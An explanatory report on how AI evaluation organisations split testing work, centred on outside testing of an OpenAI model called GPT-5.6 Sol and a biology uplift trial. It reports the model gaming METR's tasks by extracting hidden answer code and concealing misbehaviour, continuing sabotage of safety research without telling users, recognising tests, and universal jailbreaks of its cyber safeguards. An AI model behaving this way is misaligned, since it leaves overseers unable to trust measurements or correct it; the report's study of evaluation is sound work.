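# How AI evaluation organisations divide their work, and which evaluations are neglected

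## What evaluation organisations do

An AI evaluation is a structured attempt to find out what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave, or how well the people responsible for it control its risks. Much of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers, the companies that train and release these models, run their own evaluations and publish some of the results in system cards, which are reports that accompany new models. Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety evidence. Government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do similar work for the state, and university researchers contribute tests and criticism. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, estimated in NPR's *This is how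 evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

Developers use the results when deciding whether and how to release a model. If a model is very good at hacking or biology, the developer may add safeguards that make it refuse certain requests from the public. If it lies or does things nobody asked it to do, the developer may disclose the behaviour or delay the release, as NPR explains.

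### One biology test, from design to judgement

Every evaluation has three stages: someone develops the test, someone runs it on a model, and someone interprets the result. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, that covers much the same stages. They want developers to disclose what a test covers, how evaluators conducted it and how the results inform decisions.

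SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates the biological capabilities of AI models, developed the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, a fairly simple evaluation, to measure how well a model can help with ordinary laboratory work. A panel of experts chose the methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs, such as getting bacteria to take up DNA or cutting DNA with enzymes. The text-only questions cover those methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Evaluators also need a marking scheme and human scores for comparison. They have to keep the answers out of the text that developers use to train new models, so SecureBio holds some tasks back and puts distinctive strings of characters in its tests to help detect leaks. UK AISI drafts its results report before testing starts because there may be little time afterwards, according to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*,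 its account of its first year.

From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio had access to two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with the filter that normally blocks biological content turned off. During that time, it ran the test on the later version at least ten times. The model refused no questions and scored 56.2%, give or take half a point.

That was higher than the score of every human expert who had taken the test, although experts often answer only some of the questions, so the model and the experts did not always answer the same ones. An older model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, scored higher on the questions it answered, but it refused more than half of the test, and the questions it answered may have been easier than those it refused.

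A high score also does not show that a beginner could use the model to make something dangerous. UK AISI warns against making strong claims from automated tests alone, and uses them to indicate where to apply slower methods, such as expert red teaming, in which specialists probe a model by hand, and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Three biologists at SecureBio spent about 22 hours in conversation with GPT-5.5. Drawing on far more than the 56.2% score, SecureBio concluded that the model's potential to help expert actors plan remained a critical concern. It said it did not know whether a highly motivated user could get round the safeguards.

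Different organisations can handle different stages of the same biology test. SecureBio is also adapting its tests for the European Commission, which will use them in its own assessment framework. Developers report results from SecureBio's better-known Virology Capabilities Test in their system cards. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that it was among the three most common biology benchmarks (sets of questions that a computer can mark) in those cards.

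### Producing facts and judging evidence

Running the molecular biology test is an example of fact generation, which means producing new evidence about a model or company. Evidence analysis means judging what existing evidence, often the developer's own, shows about risk. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, drew this distinction after finding that much writing on AI auditing conflates the two. He classes dangerous-capability tests and attempts to break into a company's systems as fact generation, and a review of an Anthropic risk report by the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) as evidence analysis. He doubts that one organisation should necessarily do both.

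A developer might want outside assessors to review its evidence rather than gather their own, as OpenAI did when preparing to release gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI was worried that a malicious user could retrain the model for biological or cyber attacks, so it retrained the model that way itself to estimate the worst case, and asked outside assessors to review the methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) notes that few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment to repeat such an experiment. OpenAI changed the experiment in response to the assessors' comments and gave reasons for the recommendations it turned down.

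A review of this sort can catch a badly designed test or a conclusion that the data don't support, but not mistakes that only appear when somebody runs the test. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, acknowledges this limit in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025).

### What evaluators examine

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when evaluators try to get its best performance. The molecular biology test is one example. Others give the model tools and a longer task, such as breaking into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Tests of this sort have become more important because models now carry out tasks as well as answer questions. OpenAI observes in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third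 party evaluations* (2026) that many earlier evaluations treated the model as a chatbot.

An alignment evaluation looks at what a model tends to do, such as deceiving people or exceeding its instructions. In practice, it can be hard to separate from a capability evaluation. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model of June 2026, the model repeatedly cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. This was evidence about the model's conduct, but it also made the capability measurement unreliable, because the result depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating. Alignment evaluations have the further problem that a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

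Safeguard evaluations check whether the measures meant to prevent misuse or harmful behaviour work. SecureBio's BioTIER, for instance, has 542 prompts, including some a model should refuse and others it should answer, because a model that refused all biology questions would be safe but not useful. Testers also try to get past the refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying.

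Security evaluations test whether an attacker could break into or take over the developer's systems and products. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's 2025 security work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Evaluations of social impacts cover a wider range of topics. UK AISI has studied whether models' advice is safe and whether models can manipulate people's beliefs, and other researchers study effects on work or privacy.

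Finally, evaluators can examine the company instead of the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rigorous outside assessment of leading developers' safety and security practices. Good test results are less useful if the company ignores them or makes nobody responsible for acting on them.

### What access allows

Anyone can test how a released model behaves with its protections in place, without permission, through the public interface (the website or programming connection available to any customer). METR lists evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen that it carried out without company involvement. The drawbacks are that the model has already been released and that refusals can hide its knowledge. Claude Opus 4 declined over 90% of SecureBio's questions about especially dangerous human pathogens, leaving very few answers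 to score.

Developers can remove that obstacle in two ways. They can turn off the filters that sit outside the model, or they can supply a "helpful-only" version (some evaluators say "railfree"), which they have trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. With only the filters off, the model itself can still refuse. This happened in the GPT-5.5 tests, and on one set of protein-design tasks the model refused so often that SecureBio found it difficult to conclude anything from the rest. Two months later, SecureBio tested a railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the launch candidate, according to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

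Safeguard evaluation needs a model with every protection on, as customers will use it. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with the filters off, so it could not say how reliably the model would refuse dangerous requests once released. An evaluator who wants to test both a model's capabilities and its safeguards therefore needs at least two versions of it.

Some evaluators also see the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. This can reveal sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, even when the answers alone would not.

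Training checkpoints are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. A late checkpoint lets outside evaluators start before release, but it may differ from the final product. A series of checkpoints, together with the training records, can help show when a behaviour appeared and whether training rewarded it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an announcement that OpenAI will give checkpoints and training records to Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in models that secretly pursue their own goals, so that it can judge whether training encouraged models to subvert their developer's control.

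The deepest access covers a developer's internal systems, including monitoring logs, source code and incident records, and the staff who can explain them. Some questions cannot be answered without it. METR was slightly reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI noticed. If a later model misbehaved less, it might have improved or it might have learned to evade the monitoring, and METR considers it impossible to tell which from an ordinary pre-release test. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a wider study in early 2026 that used internal models and non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Embedded assessments go further, giving outsiders access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually on its premises. The terms determine how much access they get. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at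 all* (2026) objected that in many cases OpenAI could choose which staff its assessors spoke to.

### Who the organisations are

Even a single organisation's access varies by developer and model. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, offering each some internal access. Shlegeris says that Redwood Research does not depend much on official relationships with developers, and that losing them would be "a bummer" but would not threaten its existence. Some individual researchers work even less formally. In Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini said that he discloses flaws in AI models ad hoc, with no settled rule on whom to tell. Irregular, by contrast, is a regular cybersecurity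 tester for OpenAI, which has allowed reduced safeguards during such tests.

| Organisation | Type | Main question | Usual access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit | How much can AI agents do on their own, can they speed up AI research, and could they escape monitoring? | Released and pre-release models; for some studies, internal information |
| Apollo Research | Specialist evaluator | Could a model covertly work against its developer, and would anyone detect it? | Pre-release models; under the 2026 agreement, training data and flagged behaviour too, according to ITPro |
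| SecureBio | Non-profit | Could a model help someone to misuse biology, and do its safeguards work? | Pre-release models, where possible without filters or refusals |
| Irregular | Security company | Can a model carry out cyberattacks? | Pre-release models; reduced safeguards in some tests |
| Transluce | Non-profit | What do a developer's own alignment tests miss? | Under the 2026 agreement, models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved, according to Mother Jones |
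| Redwood Research | Non-profit | Could people lose control of an AI system, and does the developer's evidence rule it out? | Little reliance on official access; reviews of developers' evidence |
| Goodfire | Company | What inside a model explains unwanted behaviour? | Under the 2026 agreement, models during OpenAI's training runs, according to ITPro |
| Epoch AI | Research institute | How do models compare across developers and over time? | System cards and released models |
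| UK AISI | Government institute | Could a model aid serious misuse or escape human oversight, and do safeguards hold? | Pre-release and released models, at times with safeguards off |
| CAISI | Government institute | What can models do in cyber, chemical-biological and other security fields? | Early access under a voluntary agreement with OpenAI; released models |
| Academic groups | Universities | Do tests measure what they claim to, and what flaws do released models have? | Mostly the public interface |

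### How work comes to be neglected

With this many organisations at work, gaps are easy to overlook, and they arise in four ways.

Sometimes no independent organisation does the evaluation. Before the release of GPT-5.5, OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in the model's protections against cyber misuse. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complained that UK AISI was unable to test the final configuration properly, so the evidence that the fix had worked came from OpenAI's own red teaming.

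In other cases outsiders are willing and able to run an evaluation, but only the developer has the data. For example, only a company's internal records show how often its own AI agents try to get round restrictions during everyday internal use. METR learned of such incidents with GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI shared them, and METR could not have obtained those records just by having more money or staff.

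A measurement can go out of date when the developer replaces the model and nobody repeats the test. Automated tests are easier to keep current. SecureBio's public dashboard shows scores on the same automated tests across nine companies and more than three years. By contrast, UK AISI usually tests each expert red-teaming scenario only once, and human uplift studies take so long that it cannot run them for every capability of concern. Evaluators are therefore likely to repeat the tests a computer can mark, which often provide the evidence furthest from real use.

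The last possibility is that the work exists but the public never sees it. OpenAI's sample contract terms treat the outputs of an unreleased model as confidential and require evaluators to get written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions on GPT-5.6 Sol, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. Some secrecy is justified. SecureBio, for example, withholds details that could help someone cause harm, following a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. But *Audit Cards* (2025) argues that even a rigorous evaluation can mislead if the reporting is selective.

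An evaluation is neglected only if few organisations run it and its result could inform a decision, such as whether to release a model, what protections to add or what a government should prepare for. This would be easier to judge if evaluators defined in advance which results would call for action, as UK AISI hopes eventually to do. Several generations of OpenAI models have outscored all the human experts on the molecular biology test, so another high score would probably not change anyone's mind, and little is lost if no second organisation runs the test on the next model. But whether a determined user could have broken through GPT-5.5's refusals bore directly on its release, and SecureBio did not test that systematically in its eight days with the model.

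## Who tests new models before release: 75 system cards and GPT-5.6 Sol

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), counts the evaluations in 75 public system cards from AI developers. It traces each evaluation to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. It finds 519 evaluations and classes 68% of them as internal, an average of 4.7 per card. The other evaluations, about 166 in total, average 2.2 per card.

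These totals come from the paper's abstract, which does not explain what counted as internal. The definition could change the totals substantially because developers often run tests that somebody else wrote. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 350 virology questions from SecureBio. That test would be internal if classified by who ran it, but external if classified by who wrote the questions.

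The paper also finds that there are few outside evaluators, that the same ones appear in different developers' cards, and that some receive money from developers they help to evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources funds them, and this funding is more concentrated than chance alone would produce. One way to test this is to assign funders to evaluators at random thousands of times and count how often the result is as concentrated as the real funding. The abstract does not identify the test used or give the size of the difference.

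### What system cards leave out

A count of system cards misses tests that nobody published and outside tests that the developer did not cite. For example, it misses SecureBio's test of GPT-5.6 Sol's biology safeguards. SecureBio ran its BioTIER prompts on the model after OpenAI released it to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. The model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%, and it answered 99% of the safe ones.

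The system card that OpenAI published on 9 July does not include that result, but it does include OpenAI's own figures, which are more favourable. The model responded safely to 94.3% of the most severe biology prompts in one internal test, and OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the cases it should have caught in another. The two organisations used different prompts, so both sets of figures could be right, and SecureBio may have finished too late for its result to be included.

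Developers also decide whether outside testing happens. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores OpenAI's safety framework 25% for its provisions on third parties replicating evaluations. The framework provides for independent testing only if OpenAI judges that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that developers use this discretion to shape which findings people notice. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was a recent model, he observes that alarming capability results attract media attention and can also help the developer, because a model that could assist a hacker must be powerful. Developers can therefore boost such results by choosing who gets access and what to feature in the system card. This puts pressure on evaluators to produce more of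 these results and do less work on how often a model misbehaves. Findings about frequency are harder to publicise, because a model that schemes in 1% of cases makes almost as good a headline as one that schemes in 50%.

Leicht argues from incentives and does not count evaluations to show that this has happened. The GPT-5.6 card only partly supports his argument. The first of OpenAI's six main takeaways includes an unflattering finding about conduct, that the model goes beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI also reports that UK AISI repeatedly broke through its safeguards.

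OpenAI is more selective in summarising METR's evaluation. It reports that the model cheated unusually often and that METR did not consider its measurement robust, but leaves out the three estimates METR published. OpenAI suggests the cheating may reflect better instruction following and training for persistence. METR described the model as having undesirable tendencies, including "cheating and concealing misbehavior". Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews system cards, complains in *GPT-5.6: The System Card* that OpenAI's cards lack many things that Anthropic's include.

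*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that evaluators have an incentive to be lenient if developers can shop around for them. Leicht, by contrast, expects evaluators to favour alarming results. An evaluator could respond to both incentives by reporting impressive capabilities and then concluding that the model is safe enough to release.

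### Scores without the information to check them

Even when a result is public, outsiders may be unable to check it. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined the documentation behind 101,843 published results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Most of this material comes from leaderboards and other public collections, so it covers far more than system cards. Their software matches different names for the same model or benchmark, then checks whether each score comes with the settings needed to rerun the test.

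A report of an ordinary benchmark result needs at least two settings: the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, and the maximum output length. A report of an agent test also needs to describe the tools around the model, the evaluation plan and the limits on each attempt. Reuel and colleagues found at least one required item missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure. The plan and limits were missing for every agent test.

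In 180 cases where developers and outsiders had both reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

Some of these gaps may not exist in the original reports, because the software can only record what it finds. The project's live site, run by EvalEval, covers a larger set of 134,652 combinations and shows 78% with something missing. The difference suggests that the exact percentage depends heavily on which sources the researchers include.

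The lack of repetition is probably more serious. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. They could compare different organisations' scores on the same measure in just 181 cases, and in 94 of those the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Different settings or sampling error could explain many of these differences, but readers can't tell which score to believe without knowing the settings.

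Independent benchmark scores are common. Developers were the only source for 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks and 15.1% on agent benchmarks. But outsiders can run public benchmarks freely only after a model's release, which helps explain why internal tests dominate the system cards.

### Who tested GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol had much more outside testing than the average of 2.2 evaluations per card. Nine outside organisations took part: SecureBio, Irregular, UK AISI, METR, Apollo Research and four red-teaming organisations that OpenAI does not name. UK AISI did several separate evaluations.

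*Audit Cards*, the proposal for reporting the context of evaluations, lists six kinds of information readers need: the auditor's identity, the scope, the methods, the access and resources, the integrity of the process, and how the evaluation was reviewed. The table covers the most important of these for GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's system card and published reports from METR and SecureBio.

| Tester | Subject | Access | Duration given in the card | Main result | Publication |
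|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biology: knowledge, agent tasks and conversations with experts | Two pre-release checkpoints and a railfree version, with biological filters off | None | Scored above every human expert on all four knowledge tests | Published its own report |
| Irregular | Cyberattack skills | Not described | None | Solved 19 of 197 challenges involving unknown flaws in current products | Terms not given |
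| UK AISI | Cyberattack skills | Early access | None | Completed a 32-step simulated attack in 7 of 10 attempts | Terms not given |
| UK AISI | Sabotage of safety research, and whether monitors catch misbehaviour | Full chain of thought | None | No confirmed sabotage unless the test had already started it | Terms not given |
| UK AISI | Jailbreaks | The safety monitor's reasoning, exact policy wording and live classifier labels | "Several rounds" | Broke the cyber safeguards in every round | Terms not given |
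| METR | Long software tasks and AI research | Final and railfree versions, raw chain of thought, questionnaire answers | None | No reliable time horizon; unlikely to automate AI research fully | Own report, after OpenAI's review and approval |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and sandbagging | Not described | None | No evidence of substantially more scheming risk than earlier models | Terms not given |
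| Four unnamed red-teaming organisations | Jailbreaks in cyber and biology | The safety monitor's reasoning and live classifier labels | Over a month, from 3 June | OpenAI says it mitigated all findings before launch | Terms not given |

The duration column is nearly empty, so readers cannot distinguish a model that withstood a long search for problems from one that testers examined for a few days. The red-teaming organisations started on 3 June, 23 days before the limited release, so more than a month of testing must have taken place after the first customers had the model.

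METR disclosed what OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing, and was free to publish anything that relied only on information that had since become public. For Irregular and Apollo Research, the card contains OpenAI's summaries of their findings, and readers can't tell from it what the evaluators could have published if they disagreed.

SecureBio's account shows why it helps to test more than one version of the model. In one task, the model had to get genetic sequences past the screening that companies use before they synthesise DNA. The launch candidate refused outright, while the railfree version set a new high score, mostly by using a known method that would be inconvenient in practice. SecureBio kept control of its methods, although OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance.

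GPT-5.6 Sol's largest gain in the knowledge tests was on World-Class Bio, which covers topics that only a handful of specialists know. It scored 68%, about nine points more than GPT-5.5. SecureBio's biologists found that the model gave experts useful help on dual-use tasks, which have both legitimate and harmful applications, but that it still needed human judgement. OpenAI reports more specifically, from the same assessment, that GPT-5.6 could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience.

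### METR's three time horizons

To estimate a time horizon, METR uses software tasks that take skilled people anything from minutes to many hours, and looks at how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. In simplified form, the fitted curve is:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled person, b controls how steeply the success rate falls as t increases, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the success rate is one half. A strong model succeeds at nearly all the short tasks, so its h depends heavily on its results on the longest ones.

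The difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol was cheating, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task prohibits. The model sometimes submitted intermediate work containing code that would reveal information about the hidden tests METR used for marking. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software.

METR then had to decide how to score those attempts. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80%. If the evaluator discards the five cheating attempts, the rate is 60%, but from half as much data. Each scoring rule gives a different curve and a different value of h for the same behaviour.

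METR obtained these estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. The estimate of over 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The standard method gives a narrower interval but may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

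METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends partly on OpenAI's own data, and METR was the only outside organisation in the card that assessed self-improvement.

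UK AISI has the same problem. Every model it tested for cheating attempted it, and models did not reliably admit this when asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated most in METR's tests, a rate of 12.6% in UK AISI's cyber evaluations, between GPT-5.4's 14.1% and the 7.8% of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR suspects that prompts and the exact wording of tasks affect how often models cheat. UK AISI found no clear link between cheating and greater capability, and attributes much of the difference between models to how developers train them.

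### Where testers overlapped, and where nobody tested

Outside testing of GPT-5.6 Sol was concentrated on a few severe risks.

| Area | Outside testers in the system card |
|---|---|
| Resistance to jailbreaks | UK AISI and four red-teaming organisations |
| Cyberattack skills | Irregular and UK AISI |
| Scheming and sabotage | Apollo Research and UK AISI |
| Whether monitors can catch misbehaviour | UK AISI |
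| Biology | SecureBio |
| AI self-improvement | METR |
| Chemistry | None |
| Health advice and mental health | None |
| Factual errors | None |
| Bias | None |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions in material the model reads) | None |
| Accidental deletion of data | None |
| Protection of the model against theft | None |

Having a second cybersecurity tester was useful because the two gave different impressions of how much GPT-5.6 Sol had improved, and anyone who saw only one result could easily have misjudged the change. According to OpenAI, Irregular found the model on a par with GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger. Sol solved 9.6% of the challenges involving unknown flaws, compared with 5.4% for GPT-5.5. UK AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network suggested a larger jump, from 2 successes in 10 attempts to 7. Ten attempts per model is a small sample, so some of the difference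 may be luck. The tests also measure different skills, and UK AISI's simulation had no active defenders.

Outside testing also found weaknesses in the safeguards. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on one GPU, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. The best attack it found initially succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and OpenAI reduced that to zero. Yet UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones UK AISI reported, but UK AISI expects that more testing would find similar ones.

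On alignment, the two outside testers reached similar conclusions and had similar doubts. UK AISI found no confirmed case in which the model began sabotaging AI safety research without prompting. When UK AISI placed the model in scenarios where sabotage had already started, the model actively continued it in about 1% of cases, and usually did not tell the user. UK AISI cautioned that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested and that the scenarios were limited in range.

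Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The model may have noticed the tests less often, or it may have noticed without writing it down. But OpenAI tested for a broader behaviour, in which the model reasons about how somebody will grade or monitor it, and found more of it in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5.

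Biology and self-improvement each had one outside tester of capabilities. OpenAI's biology results can be partly checked against SecureBio's. The model scored 55.5% when OpenAI ran SecureBio's virology questions, close to the 53.5% that SecureBio obtained on its Virology Capabilities Test. No outsider repeated OpenAI's self-improvement tests, some of which use real bugs from the company's internal research.

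OpenAI rates models for biology and chemistry together, but all seven capability tests it ran for the category concern biology. It says biological threats could be more severe, and it uses the biology results as an indicator for both. As a result, the card contains no chemistry test by OpenAI or anyone else.

Another gap is that the card reports outside capability results only for Sol, not for the smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI treats both as "High" capability in biology and cybersecurity, a rating it had never given a smaller model before. Luna also lacks one of Sol's protections, a new system that monitors the model's internal activity for signs of harmful output, so the results on Sol's safeguards may not apply to it. Terra and Luna are a lower priority for testing because they are less capable, but they are also the cheapest to use at scale.

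Some areas with no outside tester may have received attention elsewhere, since researchers can test for bias or factual errors once a model is public. They cannot test a model's protection against theft this way, because that requires access to the company. Brundage and colleagues found a similar pattern across the industry in January 2026. Most outside assessments tested models' capabilities, and a small number of specialists and government agencies carried them out, often focusing on particular risks.

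### The "evals gap" of 2024, and what has changed

In November 2024, Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* warned that the need for tests that support rigorous safety claims could grow faster than the supply. Developers had promised to base important decisions on evaluations, but some of these did not exist yet, and others covered only a few of the ways something could go wrong. Apollo Research concluded that existing evaluations were spot checks rather than a thorough assessment.

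It also predicted that the gap would widen. A more capable model can do more things, so evaluators have more to test, and each test has to be more complicated. A good set of tests can take a small team several months to build. Running it may take only about a tenth of the total effort, so paying evaluators just to run tests would not solve the problem. Failing to find a dangerous ability also does not prove that the model lacks it, because a different prompt or better tools might reveal it.

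Evaluators have more realistic tests than they did in 2024. That year, Apollo Research wrote that question-and-answer tests had until recently covered most of the relevant behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol's testers had it attack simulated networks and reproduce published biological software. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that outside evaluation also appears in official rules, including the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the Illinois law SB 315.

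The stakes have risen, as Apollo Research predicted. OpenAI rated o1-preview, its strongest model at the time of the essay, as "medium" risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By July 2026, it treated even the smallest GPT-5.6 model as "High" in biology and cybersecurity, a rating that requires extra safeguards.

Coverage is still thin, however, and evaluators have to build new tests just to maintain it, because existing ones stop being useful. OpenAI suspects that two of the four tests it uses for the "High" biology threshold no longer distinguish between its best models. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 96.7% of the hacking challenges that OpenAI had selected because they were difficult for an earlier model. OpenAI also replaced some of its self-improvement tests because models were close to the maximum score or some of the problems turned out to be unsolvable.

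Evaluators' access has changed less than the tests have. Most third-party evaluations still do not include access to a developer's live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. More tests of the finished model would not provide that access.

### Who should have to prove what

Apollo Research proposed putting more money and people into evaluation. Some critics think this would make things worse. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that the whole arrangement puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

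The critic's essay starts from experts' warnings that advanced AI could cause human extinction, though the experts disagree about how likely this is and how to prevent it. It argues that a company should not be allowed to continue advanced AI research unless it can show that the research is safe. Evaluators instead assume that the company may go ahead unless somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. The public then has to find the danger, through charities and government institutes, with whatever access the company grants. Evaluators admit that they can't certify a model as safe, so the critic thinks they can't provide the assurance that matters.

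The essay adds that evaluations only help if a law stops companies from releasing dangerous models. It argues that no such law exists, and that evaluation draws talent and money away from campaigning for one. It also claims that no outside evaluation had ever forced a company to block, delay or limit a model.

In the comments, one reader pointed out that AI laws do exist, including the EU's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Texas, and said that evaluators' work had helped to get them passed. The same reader compared AI regulation to drug regulation in the United States. Companies there could sell drugs without proving that they worked until 1962, when the government began requiring proof of both safety and effectiveness. A public disaster prompted the change, but earlier regulation had helped make it possible. Another commenter argued that lawmakers will find it easier to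 require tests if competent testers already exist.

Neither METR nor UK AISI claims to have shown that a model is safe. METR wrote that the public should not treat its work on GPT-5.6 Sol as robust formal oversight, but defended it as a chance to work out how third-party evaluation should operate before a formal regime adds friction. UK AISI says its mission is to give governments an empirical understanding of the safety of frontier systems, which falls well short of approving them. These statements answer the charge that evaluators offer false assurance, but they do not explain why a company should be free to release a model while the science is still developing.

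The Frontier Model Forum describes a different division of labour, in which outside assessments can confirm claims that developers have made about their own models. This requires the developer to make a case first, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6. OpenAI itself set the thresholds for its biology tests and decided whether the models had met them. It found the models above three of the four thresholds for "High" and below all three for "Critical", and applied safeguards accordingly.

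The GPT-5.6 release also shows that outside testing can sometimes constrain developers. OpenAI changed its safeguards in response to jailbreaks found by UK AISI and the red-teaming organisations. It also began with a limited release while it worked with the US administration on a process for future models, although it said this kind of government access should not become the long-term default. OpenAI still made the model widely available, even though UK AISI expected to find more jailbreaks.

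The critic is right that the burden of proof affects the outcome. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol even though METR could not reliably measure its time horizon. If OpenAI had needed to prove the model was safe, the failed measurement would have counted against it, and OpenAI would have had a strong reason to help METR fix the test or to train a model that cheated less. But a regulator that demanded such proof would still need evaluations to judge it, including a way to measure the abilities of a model that cheats.

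## Slow and costly measurement: human trials and day-long tasks

Most of the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol ran on a computer, so evaluators can repeat them fairly quickly on the next model. Some questions need slower methods. Human uplift studies can show whether a model makes people better at a practical task, and day-long tasks can show whether it could do a substantial piece of work on its own. Both take a lot of human time, and organisations rarely carry them out.

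### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The trial tested whether AI models help people with very little laboratory experience to complete five practical tasks. Together, the tasks model the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, although participants did them separately and with non-pathogenic materials.

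An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Both groups received four hours of training in using AI models, but no training in laboratory skills apart from safety. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

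The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). If models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to models would occur about 76% of the time.

The group with AI models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The closest to significance was cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. Because so few people completed the harder tasks, the researchers later pooled all five in one statistical analysis. They estimated that AI models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Given the data and the analysis's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range. The range includes 1, which would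 mean no effect, but the estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%.

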